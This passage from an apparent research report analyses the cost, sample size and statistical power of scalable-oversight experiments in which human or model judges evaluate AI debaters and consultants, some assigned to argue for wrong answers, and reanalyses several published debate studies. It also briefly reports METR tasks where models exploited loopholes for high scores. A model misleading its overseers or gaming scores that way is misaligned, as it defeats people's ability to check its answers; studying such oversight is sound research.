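Khan and colleagues also tested debate where the judge lacked ability rather than information. GPT-4 argued before a weaker model, Claude 2, on exam-style questions that needed no hidden text, and the debates did not improve the judge's accuracy. They suspected that the judge reasoned too poorly to use the arguments. The judges in these tests were all language models that are now old, so the result is weak evidence about people, but it is a reason not to assume that a protocol that works with hidden stories will work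 on technical questions.

Bowman and colleagues used exam questions, which come closer to a real gap in knowledge between people. The questions came from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Participants were 57% accurate alone and 75% accurate when they could question a model, while the model by itself reached 66% at best. The researchers did not have to create a gap for each question, because learning the answer to one chemistry question rarely reveals the answer to the next. The experiment tested conversation with a model, not debate, and participants learned the correct answer after each question, which real overseers could not do.

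Hiding the story almost guarantees the judge's ignorance, but researchers who rely on an existing knowledge gap can't be sure how large it is for a particular person. The participant whom Bowman and colleagues excluded from the exam task scored 84% without help, while the other four averaged 57%. To find such people, a team has to measure everyone's unaided accuracy, which means paying for judgments that don't test the protocol.

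On a small budget, hidden stories are the sensible choice for testing whether judges can use evidence selected by people who may be misleading them. Buying more judgments about stories makes that result more precise, but it does not show whether judges can supervise reasoning they could not do themselves, so hidden stories are a poor choice for studying that question.

### Stronger models need harder questions

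Sandwiching requires questions on which a model does worse than experts. QuALITY met this requirement when Pang and colleagues built it. Their best model was 46.7% accurate on the hard questions, while people who read the text were 89.1% accurate. A little over two years later, Khan and colleagues reported 92.5% for a model that could read the story. The comparison favors the later model, which chose between two answers instead of four and was tested only on questions that had passed strict checks. Even so, the gap between the model and careful readers had become small.

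Debates about hidden stories still work as experiments, because researchers can hide a story from a judge no matter how good the debaters are. Experiments that rely on real differences in knowledge need questions that the judge can't answer alone, the debaters can argue about, and experts can settle. Questions can be too hard for the debaters as well as too easy. Khan and colleagues observed informally that GPT-4, which answered fewer than 40% of GPQA questions correctly, seemed to know too little to debate them persuasively. As models improve, researchers have to look for suitable questions among those that take experts longer.

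*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates how quickly this is happening. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gives models software and research tasks and works out each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. The time horizon was 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes (95% interval 170 to 729) for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest in METR's January 2026 table.

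At an assumed $100 an hour, the cost of a specialist's time for a task of that length rises from about $6 to $533. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, or every 109 days on its older set of tasks. If specialists' pay stayed the same, the cost of doing one such task by hand would double every three to four months. Oversight questions differ from METR's tasks, and checking an answer can take much less time than producing it. The estimate is therefore most relevant where an expert has to redo the work to know whether the answer is right.

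Even METR has few human measurements of long tasks. Its suite contains 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five, and the other 26 times are estimates. The previous suite had 14 such tasks, six of them measured. METR does not say whether cost was the reason it measured so few, but three eight-hour attempts at each of the 26 unmeasured tasks would take 624 hours, or $62,400 at $100 an hour, and some attempts would fail.

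METR can use estimated times because it scores the models' work separately. An oversight team cannot estimate its ground truth, because every accuracy figure depends on it. Long tasks also need repairs after they are in use. When METR updated its suite, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, models could exploit loopholes to get high scores, or the scoring contained errors. A budget for long questions should therefore include expert time after the first sessions to fix the faults that judges and debaters find.

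A team that can't afford this can use a weaker model as the expert. An older model still makes mistakes on questions that specialists can settle in half an hour, so the questions stay cheap and the gap between model and specialist stays wide. However, the judges see weaker arguments and more obvious errors than they would with a current model. A protocol that fails under these conditions is probably not worth testing on expensive questions, but one that succeeds still has to be tested with a stronger model.

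## How many judgments a study needs and what a budget can detect

The price of a judgment determines how many a team can buy. Whether that is enough depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. The required number is simplest to calculate when judgments are independent, meaning no two share a judge, a question or a transcript. Few oversight experiments meet this condition, so the simple calculation usually gives only a minimum sample size.

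### Sample size for two protocols

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true accuracies under two protocols, with n judgments under each. The standard error of the difference is

**SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n}**

A difference is statistically significant when it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push the observed difference below the line half the time, and the power would be 50%. An estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value only 20% of the time, so 80% power requires a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.8 × SE and solving for n gives

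**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Suppose judges are 84% accurate under debate, as in the study by Michael and colleagues, and 74% accurate under another protocol. The part in square brackets is 0.1344 + 0.1924 = 0.3268. Multiplying this by 7.85 (the squared term before rounding) and dividing by 0.01 gives 257 judgments per protocol. The table shows the results for smaller differences too, with the total cost of both protocols at two of the prices estimated earlier, $6 for a short session with AI debaters and $40 for a debate between people.

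| Accuracy under the other protocol | Difference | Judgments per protocol | Total cost at $6 | Total cost at $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 10 points | 257 | about $3,100 | about $20,600 |
| 79% | 5 points | 943 | about $11,300 | about $75,400 |
| 82% | 2 points | about 5,500 | about $66,000 | about $440,000 |

Halving the difference a study is designed to detect roughly quadruples its cost. The number of judgments needed also depends on accuracy, because right-or-wrong scores vary most when judges are right half the time. Detecting a difference between 55% and 45% takes 389 judgments per protocol, about 50% more than detecting one between 84% and 74%. Harder questions therefore require more judgments, and each judgment also costs more.

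### What a budget can detect

Most teams start with a budget and need to know what it can detect. If a team divides a budget B equally between two protocols that cost c per judgment, it can buy B ÷ 2c judgments of each. When both accuracies are close to p, the formula becomes

**minimum detectable difference ≈ 5.6 × √[p(1 − p) × c ÷ B]**

The next table assumes 79% accuracy and, as before, independent judgments. Its highest price, $80, is twice the estimate for a human debate about a story and just over half the estimate for a debate between specialists.

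| Cost per judgment | Detectable with $10,000 | Detectable with $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| $6 | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |
| $20 | 10.2 points | 5.1 points |
| $40 | 14.4 points | 7.2 points |
| $80 | 20.4 points | 10.2 points |

At $80 a judgment, $10,000 buys 125 judgments, and a study of that size would probably fail to detect a ten-point gain in accuracy from a protocol. A team with this budget can look for a larger effect, for instance by comparing debate with no help. To compare two good protocols, it would need more money or a cheaper design before starting.

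On a fixed budget, adding protocols makes each comparison less precise. With $10,000 at $6 a judgment, the minimum detectable difference between any two protocols is 5.6 points when the study has two protocols, 6.8 when it has three, and 7.9 when it has four.

When one protocol costs more per judgment than the other, a fixed budget gives the most precise comparison if the number of judgments for each protocol is inversely proportional to the square root of its price. With $10,000 and prices of $40 and $10, a team could buy 200 judgments of each protocol and detect a difference of 11.4 points. Buying about 167 of the expensive judgments and 333 of the cheap ones lowers the detectable difference to 10.8 points. The gain is small, so a team with a good reason to keep the numbers equal loses little precision.

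### Judgments that share a judge or a question

Because judges differ in skill, two judgments by the same person tend to resemble each other. If a team recruits several unusually good judges for one protocol, collecting more judgments from them will not correct the resulting error. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between judges. At an average accuracy of 79%, a ρ of 0.05 means that judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

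When each judge gives m judgments, all under the same protocol, the variance of the result grows by the design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

When each judge gives 18 judgments, even a weak correlation between judgments from the same judge (ρ = 0.05) produces a design effect of 1.85. The 1,667 judgments that $10,000 buys at $6 each then provide as much information as about 900 independent ones, and the minimum detectable difference rises from 5.6 points to 7.6.

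Judgments of the same question also resemble each other, since some questions are harder than others. Most oversight experiments have both kinds of correlation because they use a crossed design, in which each judge answers many questions and many judges answer each question. Adding judges reduces the uncertainty that comes from differences between judges, but only adding questions reduces the uncertainty that comes from differences between questions.

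*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how severe this limit can be when a study has few raters. Three annotators each scored the same 290 items in a benchmark of emotional language generated by AI systems. The reliability coefficient, which would be 1 if the scores reflected only real differences between systems, was 0.336. Reaching the usual target of 0.8 would take 27 annotators, and with only three, even 500,000 sentences would not be enough. Leaving out one annotator moved the third-place model to first, and leaving out another dropped it to eighth. People disagree more about emotional language than about questions such as why a character sold some guns, so oversight studies should need fewer judges, but they face the same kind of limit.

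A comparison of protocols can avoid part of the problem. If the same judges and questions appear under both protocols, a skilled judge raises both accuracies and a hard question lowers both, so much of this variation cancels. The variation that remains is in the protocol's effect. Debate may help a great deal on one question and do harm on another, or help trusting judges more than suspicious ones. For N judgments divided equally between two protocols, with q questions and j judges,

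**variance of the difference ≈ u² ÷ q + v² ÷ j + 4p(1 − p) ÷ N**

Here u is the standard deviation of the protocol's effect across questions, and v is its standard deviation across judges. The last term is the variance for independent judgments, which slightly overstates the remaining variance because p(1 − p) also includes some of the variation between judges and questions.

Suppose debate raises accuracy by ten points on average and u is 20 points. The effect of debate is then between −10 and +30 points on roughly two-thirds of the questions. With 47 questions, the first term alone gives a standard error of 2.9 points. Even with unlimited judges and judgments, the study could not reliably detect an average effect smaller than about eight points.

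This limit applies only if the researchers want to draw conclusions about questions they did not use. If they claim only that debate helped on these 47 questions, they can leave out u² ÷ q. However, few readers care about these particular questions on old science fiction, and a reader will naturally take the result as evidence about similar questions.

The same point applies to replications. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, a paper on psychology experiments, recommends that researchers replicate a study with new stimuli as well as new participants, and often with more stimuli. A team that gave the same questions about stories to new judges would learn whether the result depended on the original judges, but not whether it depended on the questions.

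### An example with 21 judges and 47 questions

The main human experiment by Khan and colleagues compared static and interactive versions of both debate and consultancy. In the interactive versions, the judge could question the AI models between rounds. In the static versions, the judge read a finished transcript. For static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions in that transcript.

The judges had four weeks to complete the 47 questions and saw each one once. The team assigned protocols using a Latin square, a rotation in which different judges see the same question under different protocols. Each judge therefore worked under all four protocols, and each question had four to eight judgments under each protocol. Judges did not learn whether they were right.

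The team also randomly chose which answer each consultant would defend, without forcing an even split for each judge. With an even split, a judge who had agreed with the first several consultants might have started to expect dishonest ones. Random assignment gave some judges more dishonest consultants than others, so the researchers calculated accuracy separately for consultants with correct and incorrect answers and averaged the two figures.

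Judges gave the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, making 161 errors in 953 judgments in total. They were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) versions. Accuracy was the same in static and interactive debate, so questioning the debaters did not help.

Khan and colleagues show 95% intervals as error bars on a chart. If all 953 judgments were independent and about half came from debates, the intervals would run from 85% to 91% for debate and from 74% to 82% for consultancy. The ten-point difference would have an interval from 5 to 15 points. This calculation treats judgments as independent even when they share a judge or a question. The researchers mention no adjustment for this when they report these results.

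How much this matters depends on how much the effect of debate varied. If its standard deviation were 20 points across questions and 10 points across judges, the standard error of the difference would rise from 2.4 points to 4.4, and the interval would run from about 1 to 19 points. Debate would still be ahead, but the data would be compatible with an advantage too small to matter in practice. Smaller standard deviations would give a narrower interval.

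The separate comparisons are less secure than the combined one because each has only about 238 judgments per protocol. Even if the judgments are independent, a sample this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9.6 points. The evidence is much stronger for static debate than for interactive debate. If the reported tests treated judgments as independent, a 1% increase in the standard error would make the interactive result non-significant, while the static result would remain significant until its standard error grew by 68%, equivalent to a design effect of 2.8.

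In the published results, judges' accuracy varied more in consultancy than in debate, mainly because some people were much better than others at resisting a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. This suggests that debate helped some judges more than others. Any estimate of how much more is imprecise, because each judge saw only about 23 debates and 23 consultancies. With so few, chance alone would give judges' measured accuracies a standard deviation of about seven percentage points in debate and nine in consultancy.

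Judges' errors in debate do not seem to have been concentrated on a few questions. When Khan and colleagues combined several judges' answers to the same question, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Voting helps little on questions that nearly every judge gets wrong. If six judges each had an independent 12% chance of error, a majority vote would be right about 99% of the time, so errors on the same question may have been only weakly related. The comparison is rough because a simple majority vote does not take confidence into account.

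The team generated a new transcript for every judgment, which may have helped keep these errors independent. The most common problem in the debates that judges got wrong was that the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, which contributed to 67% of the errors. If several judges had read the same weak debate, many of them would probably have made the same mistake.

### How many judgments to collect from each judge

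Reusing judges spreads the cost of recruiting them but increases the design effect. If ρ is known, a team can calculate the best compromise:

**m = √[(cost per judge ÷ cost per judgment) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ]**

This formula gives the value of m that minimizes the cost per independent judgment. A judge who costs C to recruit and c per judgment costs C + mc in total and contributes the equivalent of m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent judgments. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives an equivalent formula for trials that assign whole groups, such as clinics or schools, to a treatment, with clinics in place of judges and patients in place of judgments.

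With $100 per judge, $6 per judgment and a ρ of 0.05, the best number of judgments per judge is about 18. The table shows what a $10,000 budget would buy at these prices if each judge worked under only one protocol.

| Judgments per judge | Judges | Total judgments | Equivalent independent judgments | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76 | 380 | 317 | 12.8 points |
| 10 | 62 | 620 | 428 | 11.0 points |
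| 18 | 48 | 864 | 467 | 10.6 points |
| 30 | 35 | 1,050 | 429 | 11.0 points |
| 45 | 27 | 1,215 | 380 | 11.7 points |
| 100 | 14 | 1,400 | 235 | 14.9 points |

Anything between 10 and 30 judgments per judge works almost as well as 18, so a rough guess at ρ is good enough. The design with 100 judgments per judge is the worst of the six, even though it collects the most data. The recruiting cost and the design effect also greatly affect what the budget can detect. When judgments were independent and cost $6 each in total, the same $10,000 was enough to detect a difference of 5.6 points.

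The COVID-19 study collected an average of 13.2 sessions per judge, which is fairly close to the optimum under the rule. With estimated costs of $28.68 to screen each judge and $3.91 per session, the optimum is about 12 sessions per judge if ρ is 0.05.

Khan and colleagues spent more on each judge. The earlier estimate of $185 per retained judge covered 24 training questions, but the team then used 24 more to decide whom to keep, which brings the cost to about $370. At that cost, the rule gives about 36 judgments per judge, compared with the average of 45 that the team collected.

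If each judge works under both protocols, differences in overall skill largely cancel, and only differences in how the protocol affects each judge remain. The appropriate ρ is then smaller, which favors more judgments per judge. With a ρ of 0.01, the best number in the $100 example rises from 18 to about 41. *Power Contours*, a paper on experimental psychology and neuroscience, describes simulations in which power stayed almost constant when fewer participants each completed more trials. The simulations assumed that everyone's true effect had the same direction. A team that expects debate to help almost every judge can therefore worry less about having few judges, if it has enough questions.

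A similar calculation shows how many people should judge each transcript. For the earlier $15 debate with 48 drafts per argument, the best number is about three if judgments of the same transcript have a ρ of 0.2 and each costs $5.40 in wages. With three judges, the equivalent of one independent judgment costs $14.56. With ten, it costs $19.32, only slightly less than the $20.40 it costs to give every judge a new transcript.

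### More questions or more judges per question

A team with money for 1,000 judgments could ask 20 people about each of 50 questions or five people about each of 200. The second design halves the standard error that comes from sampling questions, because that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. If questions are free, the team should use as many as possible and needs only one judgment of each question under each protocol.

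Studies of how people rate the output of AI models disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or on more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies that collected one rating per document with studies that collected two ratings of half as many documents. The single-rating studies ranked systems more consistently, so the researchers recommend rating more items. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, recommend more ratings per item. They fitted a simulation to real sets of ratings and varied how it spent a fixed budget. For many measures, five to ten ratings per item were too few, and as many as 100 could make the results more reliable.

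The disagreement probably arises because the studies use ratings for different purposes. Homan and colleagues consider subjective tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic, in which the spread of opinion is the correct answer. A handful of responses measures that spread poorly. In an oversight experiment, the researchers know the correct answer in advance, so even a single judgment can be scored. They usually want to estimate average accuracy, which is a reason to prefer more questions.

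*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this explanation. The researchers simulated comparisons between two AI models, one slightly worse than the other, and looked for the fewest ratings that gave a significant result. The best design had one rating per comment when they measured accuracy on social media comments, and 40 ratings per conversation when they measured it on conversations that people had rated for safety. In both cases a vote among raters decided the correct answer, so extra ratings could improve the answer key as well as the measurement. Oversight researchers usually pay for the key separately.

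The same simulations show that ignoring shared raters can lead a team to buy far too few ratings. The social media comments came in batches of 20, and the same people rated the whole batch. When Pandita and colleagues ignored this, 500 ratings were enough to find a significant difference in accuracy. When they kept the batches together, they needed 2,500. The fivefold increase is approximate because they tested only a few budget sizes, and none between 1,000 and 2,500.

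When new questions cost money, a team can use the variance formula to work out the most it should pay for them. Suppose a team wants 80% power to detect a ten-point difference, with accuracy near 79%. Each judge costs $100 to recruit and $6 per judgment, and works under both protocols. As in the earlier example, the effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions and ten across judges. For each number of questions, the table gives the cheapest combination of judges and judgments, excluding the cost of the questions.

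| Questions | Judges | Judgments | Cost of judges and judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 or fewer | no number is enough | no number is enough | not possible |
| 47 | 71 | about 2,350 | about $21,100 |
| 100 | 34 | about 1,140 | about $10,200 |
| 200 | 28 | about 930 | about $8,300 |

Going from 47 questions to 100 saves about $10,900, or $205 per added question. The added questions are therefore worth buying at $97 each, the earlier estimate for a hard question with its own story. Going from 100 to 200 saves only about $19 per added question, so it is worthwhile only if the questions are nearly free. At $460 each, the estimate for questions written by specialists, even the first increase costs more than it saves, and the team would do better to pay for more judges and judgments.

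## Conclusions drawn from too few judgments

A study with too few judgments has low power, so it often misses a real difference between protocols. If it finds a significant difference, the estimate is usually too large. Its conclusion may also depend on choices researchers make during analysis, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare. All three problems have occurred in experiments on debate and related protocols.

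### Exaggerated differences and wrong signs

Suppose the estimated difference between two protocols has a standard error of 4.9 points. An observed difference is then significant only if it is at least 9.6 points (1.96 × 4.9). If debate's true advantage is 5 points, a result in debate's favor is significant only when chance adds at least 4.6 points, so any such result will be at least 1.9 times the true advantage.

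The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin described this problem in a 2014 paper and named two kinds of error. A type M (magnitude) error is a significant result that overstates the effect. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. A type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. To calculate how common these errors are, a researcher assumes a true difference, works out how estimates would scatter around it, and looks only at the significant ones. The table does this for a standard error of 4.9 points.

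| True difference | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6.9% | 11.6 points | 5.8 | 13% |
| 5 points | 17.5% | 12.2 points | 2.4 | 0.8% |
| 10 points | 53% | 13.7 points | 1.4 | under 0.1% |
| 15 points | 86% | 16.2 points | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

If the true difference were 2 points, about one significant result in eight would favor the worse protocol. If it were 5 points, significant results would rarely favor the worse protocol, but the average significant estimate would still be more than twice the true difference. Gelman and Carlin advise researchers to base the assumed difference on outside evidence, because a small study's own estimate may already be exaggerated. A team that observed a 10-point difference and assumed it was the true difference would calculate 53% power and an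 exaggeration ratio of only 1.4.

### Two early studies that found no benefit

The first tests of debate on QuALITY questions found that it did not help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question and to pick supporting quotations. They then gave 194 Mechanical Turk workers 90 seconds with the full story. Workers saw the story alone, with the quotations, or with the quotations and both arguments. Each worker rotated through these three conditions but never judged the same question twice.

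The team reported accuracy separately for three groups of questions, which differed in how the team had chosen the wrong answer. Workers who saw only the quotations were 72% to 74% accurate. Those who also saw the arguments were 68% to 72% accurate, which was 1.6 to 4.6 points lower, depending on the group. Workers who had only the story were the least accurate, at 63% to 70%. Seeing both arguments and quotations therefore raised accuracy by one to five points over the story alone, but the arguments seem to have contributed nothing to this gain.

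Parrish and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but we can estimate one. They released 2,944 arguments, two for each of 1,472 questions, and three workers judged each question in each condition, which makes at least 4,400 judgments per condition. If the judgments were independent, the standard error of the difference between conditions would be about one point. If we take −2.5 points as a rough overall effect of the arguments, the interval would run from about −4.4 to −0.6. Even if shared judges and questions doubled the standard error, the upper end would be a gain of only one or two points, so the study is unlikely to have missed a useful benefit from one-turn arguments.

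The team could afford so many judgments because each was cheap. Workers earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, which averages about 44 cents per judgment at 72% accuracy. The 13,200 judgments therefore cost about $5,800 before platform fees, and writing the arguments cost about as much. The 154 human debates that Michael and colleagues ran later cost an estimated $6,200. However, the cheap judgments were a weaker test of debate because judges could skim the story themselves.

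In the next study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers added a rebuttal to each argument. The researchers hired 32 judges, tested them in a pilot and kept the 16 best. Judges could decline to answer, and the first payment scheme made answering worthwhile if they were at least 60% sure. After finding that judges were overconfident, the researchers changed the payments to raise that threshold to 75%.

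Among judges who gave an answer under the first scheme, accuracy after the rebuttals was about 78% with arguments and 81% without them. Under the stricter scheme, it was 83% either way. None of these differences was significant. The payment scheme had no significant effect on accuracy if the researchers left out abstentions, but it did if they counted them as wrong answers.

The claim in this study's title, that two-turn debate doesn't help, is much less secure than the same claim about one turn, because this study could more easily have missed a benefit. The degrees of freedom in its statistical test suggest that it analyzed only 13 judges. Suppose each judge gave 100 verdicts with arguments and 100 without, and the effect of arguments had a standard deviation of ten points across judges. The standard error would be about 3.2 points, and the true difference would have to be nine or ten points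 for the study to have 80% power. A 95% confidence interval around the observed average of −1.7 would run from about −9 to +5.

### Ten points at p = 0.04

Michael and colleagues reported the first significant benefit from debate. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies.

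A ten-point difference with a p-value of 0.04 is 2.05 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 4.9 points, the value used in the table above. If the true advantage of debate were 5 points, a study like this would have about 17.5% power, and its significant results would overstate the advantage by a factor of 2.4 on average. The observed difference of ten points was barely above the 9.6 needed for significance.

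The result looks slightly weaker when recalculated from the individual verdicts. The percentages in the error analysis correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies. With these counts, the difference is 10.5 percentage points, with a standard 95% interval from almost exactly zero to 21. One more wrong verdict in a debate would have raised the p-value from 0.043 to 0.059. Yates's continuity correction, a common adjustment for small samples, would have raised it to 0.063 on the actual data. Many statisticians consider this correction too cautious, but it is a reasonable choice, and with it the difference would not have been significant at the 0.05 level.

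To check whether differences between judges could explain the result, Michael and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for each judge's general skill and for how well that judge did under each protocol. The odds of a correct verdict were about half as high in consultancy as in debate (p = 0.0487). They also found little sign that verdicts on the same story or question resembled each other, but they had so few repeated judgments that they could easily have missed a moderate resemblance.

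The researchers also did not randomly assign sessions to the protocols, a weakness of the study that more judgments would not have fixed. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June, and the group of participants changed in between. Participants already had plenty of practice with debate while they were still learning how to question a consultant, which may have favored debate.

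With AI debaters, the difference was two points in favor of consultancy, with an interval from 14.5 points in favor of consultancy to 10.5 in favor of debate. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data can't rule out an advantage for debate as large as the one found with human debaters.

### The dispute over the result

After the paper appeared, a critic argued in a public discussion that its result was effectively negative. The study had four settings, which gives six pairwise comparisons, and among the accuracy comparisons that mattered, only one was significant, with p = 0.04. The critic admitted to not having read the paper closely enough to know whether the researchers had corrected for multiple tests, but suspected that they would have presented almost any result as promising. If there were no real differences and the six comparisons were independent, the chance of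 at least one significant result would be 26%. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by six, giving 0.008, and the p-value of 0.04 is well above that.

One of the authors replied that they had made no correction because human debate against human consultancy was the main comparison from the start. They had expected the two protocols to diverge as debaters became more skilled. The author agreed that more data would have been better but said it took a lot of time and effort to collect. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that some of the same researchers had published the two earlier studies and had put the failure to find a benefit in the titles.

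The reply answers the charge of picking the best of six comparisons well, because researchers don't need to correct for comparisons they never intended to rely on. It would be stronger if the team had publicly registered its plan before collecting data, especially since it had already been collecting debates for months when it developed consultancy. However, planning a comparison in advance does nothing to prevent exaggeration, which depends on the standard error and the significance threshold, so the critic had a better case against the precision of the ten-point estimate than against the way the team chose it.

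The discussion also revealed that the two judges who were right in all 36 of their human debates had both co-written the paper. Without their debates, accuracy in human debate falls from 84% to 80%, and its lead over consultancy shrinks to about six points. This shows how much a study of this size can depend on who happens to judge, although it is not a fair reanalysis, because it excludes these debates because the judges did well in them but keeps the same judges' consultancies.

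The positive result is compatible with the earlier ones because the studies used different protocols and made different comparisons. Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges, let them question the debaters, and let each debate continue until the judge was satisfied. Debaters always had to expect another reply, which may have discouraged them from lying. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped people who already had the quotations, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposing experts were better than one.

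### What later studies did to the claim

Khan and colleagues found the same ten-point advantage in their main test of 953 judgments, using new judges and AI debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a benefit outside fiction. These studies make it much less likely that chance alone produced the earlier result. Carro and colleagues (2026) also found that people became 16 points more accurate after a debate, but their study had no consultancy group, so it provides little evidence on whether two debaters are better than one consultant.

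The size of debate's advantage also depends on the version of consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with several alternatives, using a language model as the judge. The judge was nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant, on both harder questions (65.7% against 56.7%) and easier ones. In double consultancy, where separate consultants argue for each answer, the judge was 62.0% accurate on the harder questions and 82.2% on the easier ones. Debate's lead over double consultancy was 3.7 points on the harder questions and only 0.3 on the easier ones.

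Much of debate's advantage over a single consultant may therefore come from the judge hearing both sides, and relatively little from the rebuttals. Model judges may not behave like people, but if the pattern holds for people, measuring what rebuttals add would take a far larger study. At about 80% accuracy, detecting a difference of 3.7 points takes roughly 1,800 independent judgments per protocol.

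A result is fragile if a small change in the data or the analysis would change its conclusion, and false if it reports an effect that doesn't exist. The result at p = 0.04 was fragile, and a reader in 2023 had good reason to doubt the size of the effect. Later studies could not make the original study more precise, but they gave independent evidence that the effect exists for questions about hidden stories.

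### Excluding the best participants

With only a few participants, excluding one can noticeably change an average. Bowman and colleagues had five people answer 100 questions with a model's help and another 100 without it, in each of two tasks. After seeing the results, they dropped the best unaided scorer from each task. The person dropped from the timed story questions scored 89% without help, while the other four averaged 49%. On the exam questions, the corresponding scores were 84% and 57%.

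The researchers excluded both people because each had done better alone than the model did at its best, which left no expertise gap to study. They could not completely rule out cheating but thought it more likely that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They acknowledged that the exclusions create a selection effect and make it harder to see cases in which the model doesn't help.

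The effect on the results depends on the comparison. Suppose the excluded people had scored exactly the same with the model as without it. Including them would reduce the average gain from the model's help by a fifth:

| Task | Gain with four people | Gain with all five | Lead over the best model result with four | Lead with all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 18.2 points | 14.6 points | 9.8 points | 11.5 points |
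| Timed story questions | 28.2 points | 22.6 points | 9.9 points | 12.3 points |

Including the two excluded people would increase the lead of assisted people over the model alone, but for the wrong reason, since they could beat the model unaided. The exclusions were reasonable and did not create the main finding. A team can avoid the problem by setting a maximum unaided score in advance and applying it to a separate set of screening questions.

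The small number of people limits the conclusions more than these exclusions do. Each average comes from 400 judgments by only four people. If the gain had a standard deviation of 10 points across people, its standard error would be 5 points. With four people, a 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors on either side instead of 2, so the 18-point gain on exam questions could be anywhere from 2 to 34 points for people in general. The consistency of the results offers some reassurance, since all eight remaining participants scored above 71% with help, while the model alone never exceeded 67% on either task.

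The reason people did better is less clear. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations about exam questions and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly (p = 0.013). Accuracy was highest when they did not consult the model. The researchers suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This would raise accuracy without any real checking, and would stop working once models could correctly answer nearly every question that participants could.

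This explanation is plausible but not established. Hard questions could lead people both to send more messages and to make more mistakes. The analysis also shares some of the debate study's weaknesses, since it treats 399 answers from four people as independent and includes several related tests with p-values around 0.04. It is more convincing because the pattern appeared again in a replication with a stronger model. The pattern did not appear for the story questions, which participants could not have answered from their own knowledge.

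### Two null results with different precision

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own to test whether extra help improves on open consultancy. In both, a participant who always accepted the model's answer would score 75%. Neither kind of help produced an overall advantage, but one experiment can rule out much smaller benefits than the other.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language, after talking with a model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments were 73% accurate (95% interval 69% to 77%), compared with 69% (65% to 73%) for the others. Only those who had not read the arguments did significantly worse than the model alone (p = 0.003, compared with p = 0.37 for those who had).

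Concluding that the arguments helped requires a direct comparison between the groups, which these p-values do not provide. The reported intervals imply a difference of four points, with an interval from about −2 to +10. The planned test of whether arguments increased the improvement in accuracy was not significant either (p = 0.43). This experiment therefore neither shows a benefit nor rules out one as large as the advantage of debate over consultancy in other studies.

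The arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong (p < 0.001). These cases matter most for oversight, and participants got only 72 of the 192 right. The researchers found this effect while exploring the data, and each participant contributed only one such case, so another experiment is needed to confirm it. They note that Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024 with language models as judges, so the effect is a good candidate for a larger test.

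In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Everyone saw the model's answer, and half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it (p = 0.19). The researchers had planned for 90% power to detect an improvement of about eight points. Participants' scores varied little, with standard deviations of 6 and 4 points in the two groups, so the standard error of the difference was about one point. The confidence interval for the list's effect runs from roughly −3 to +1 points, which rules out a useful benefit on these questions.

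Participants earned $17.50 per question, so this precision cost about $89,000 for 5,088 judgments, before bonuses. The researchers also found that people who had researched each question for 20 minutes were no more accurate than someone who simply accepted the model's answer.

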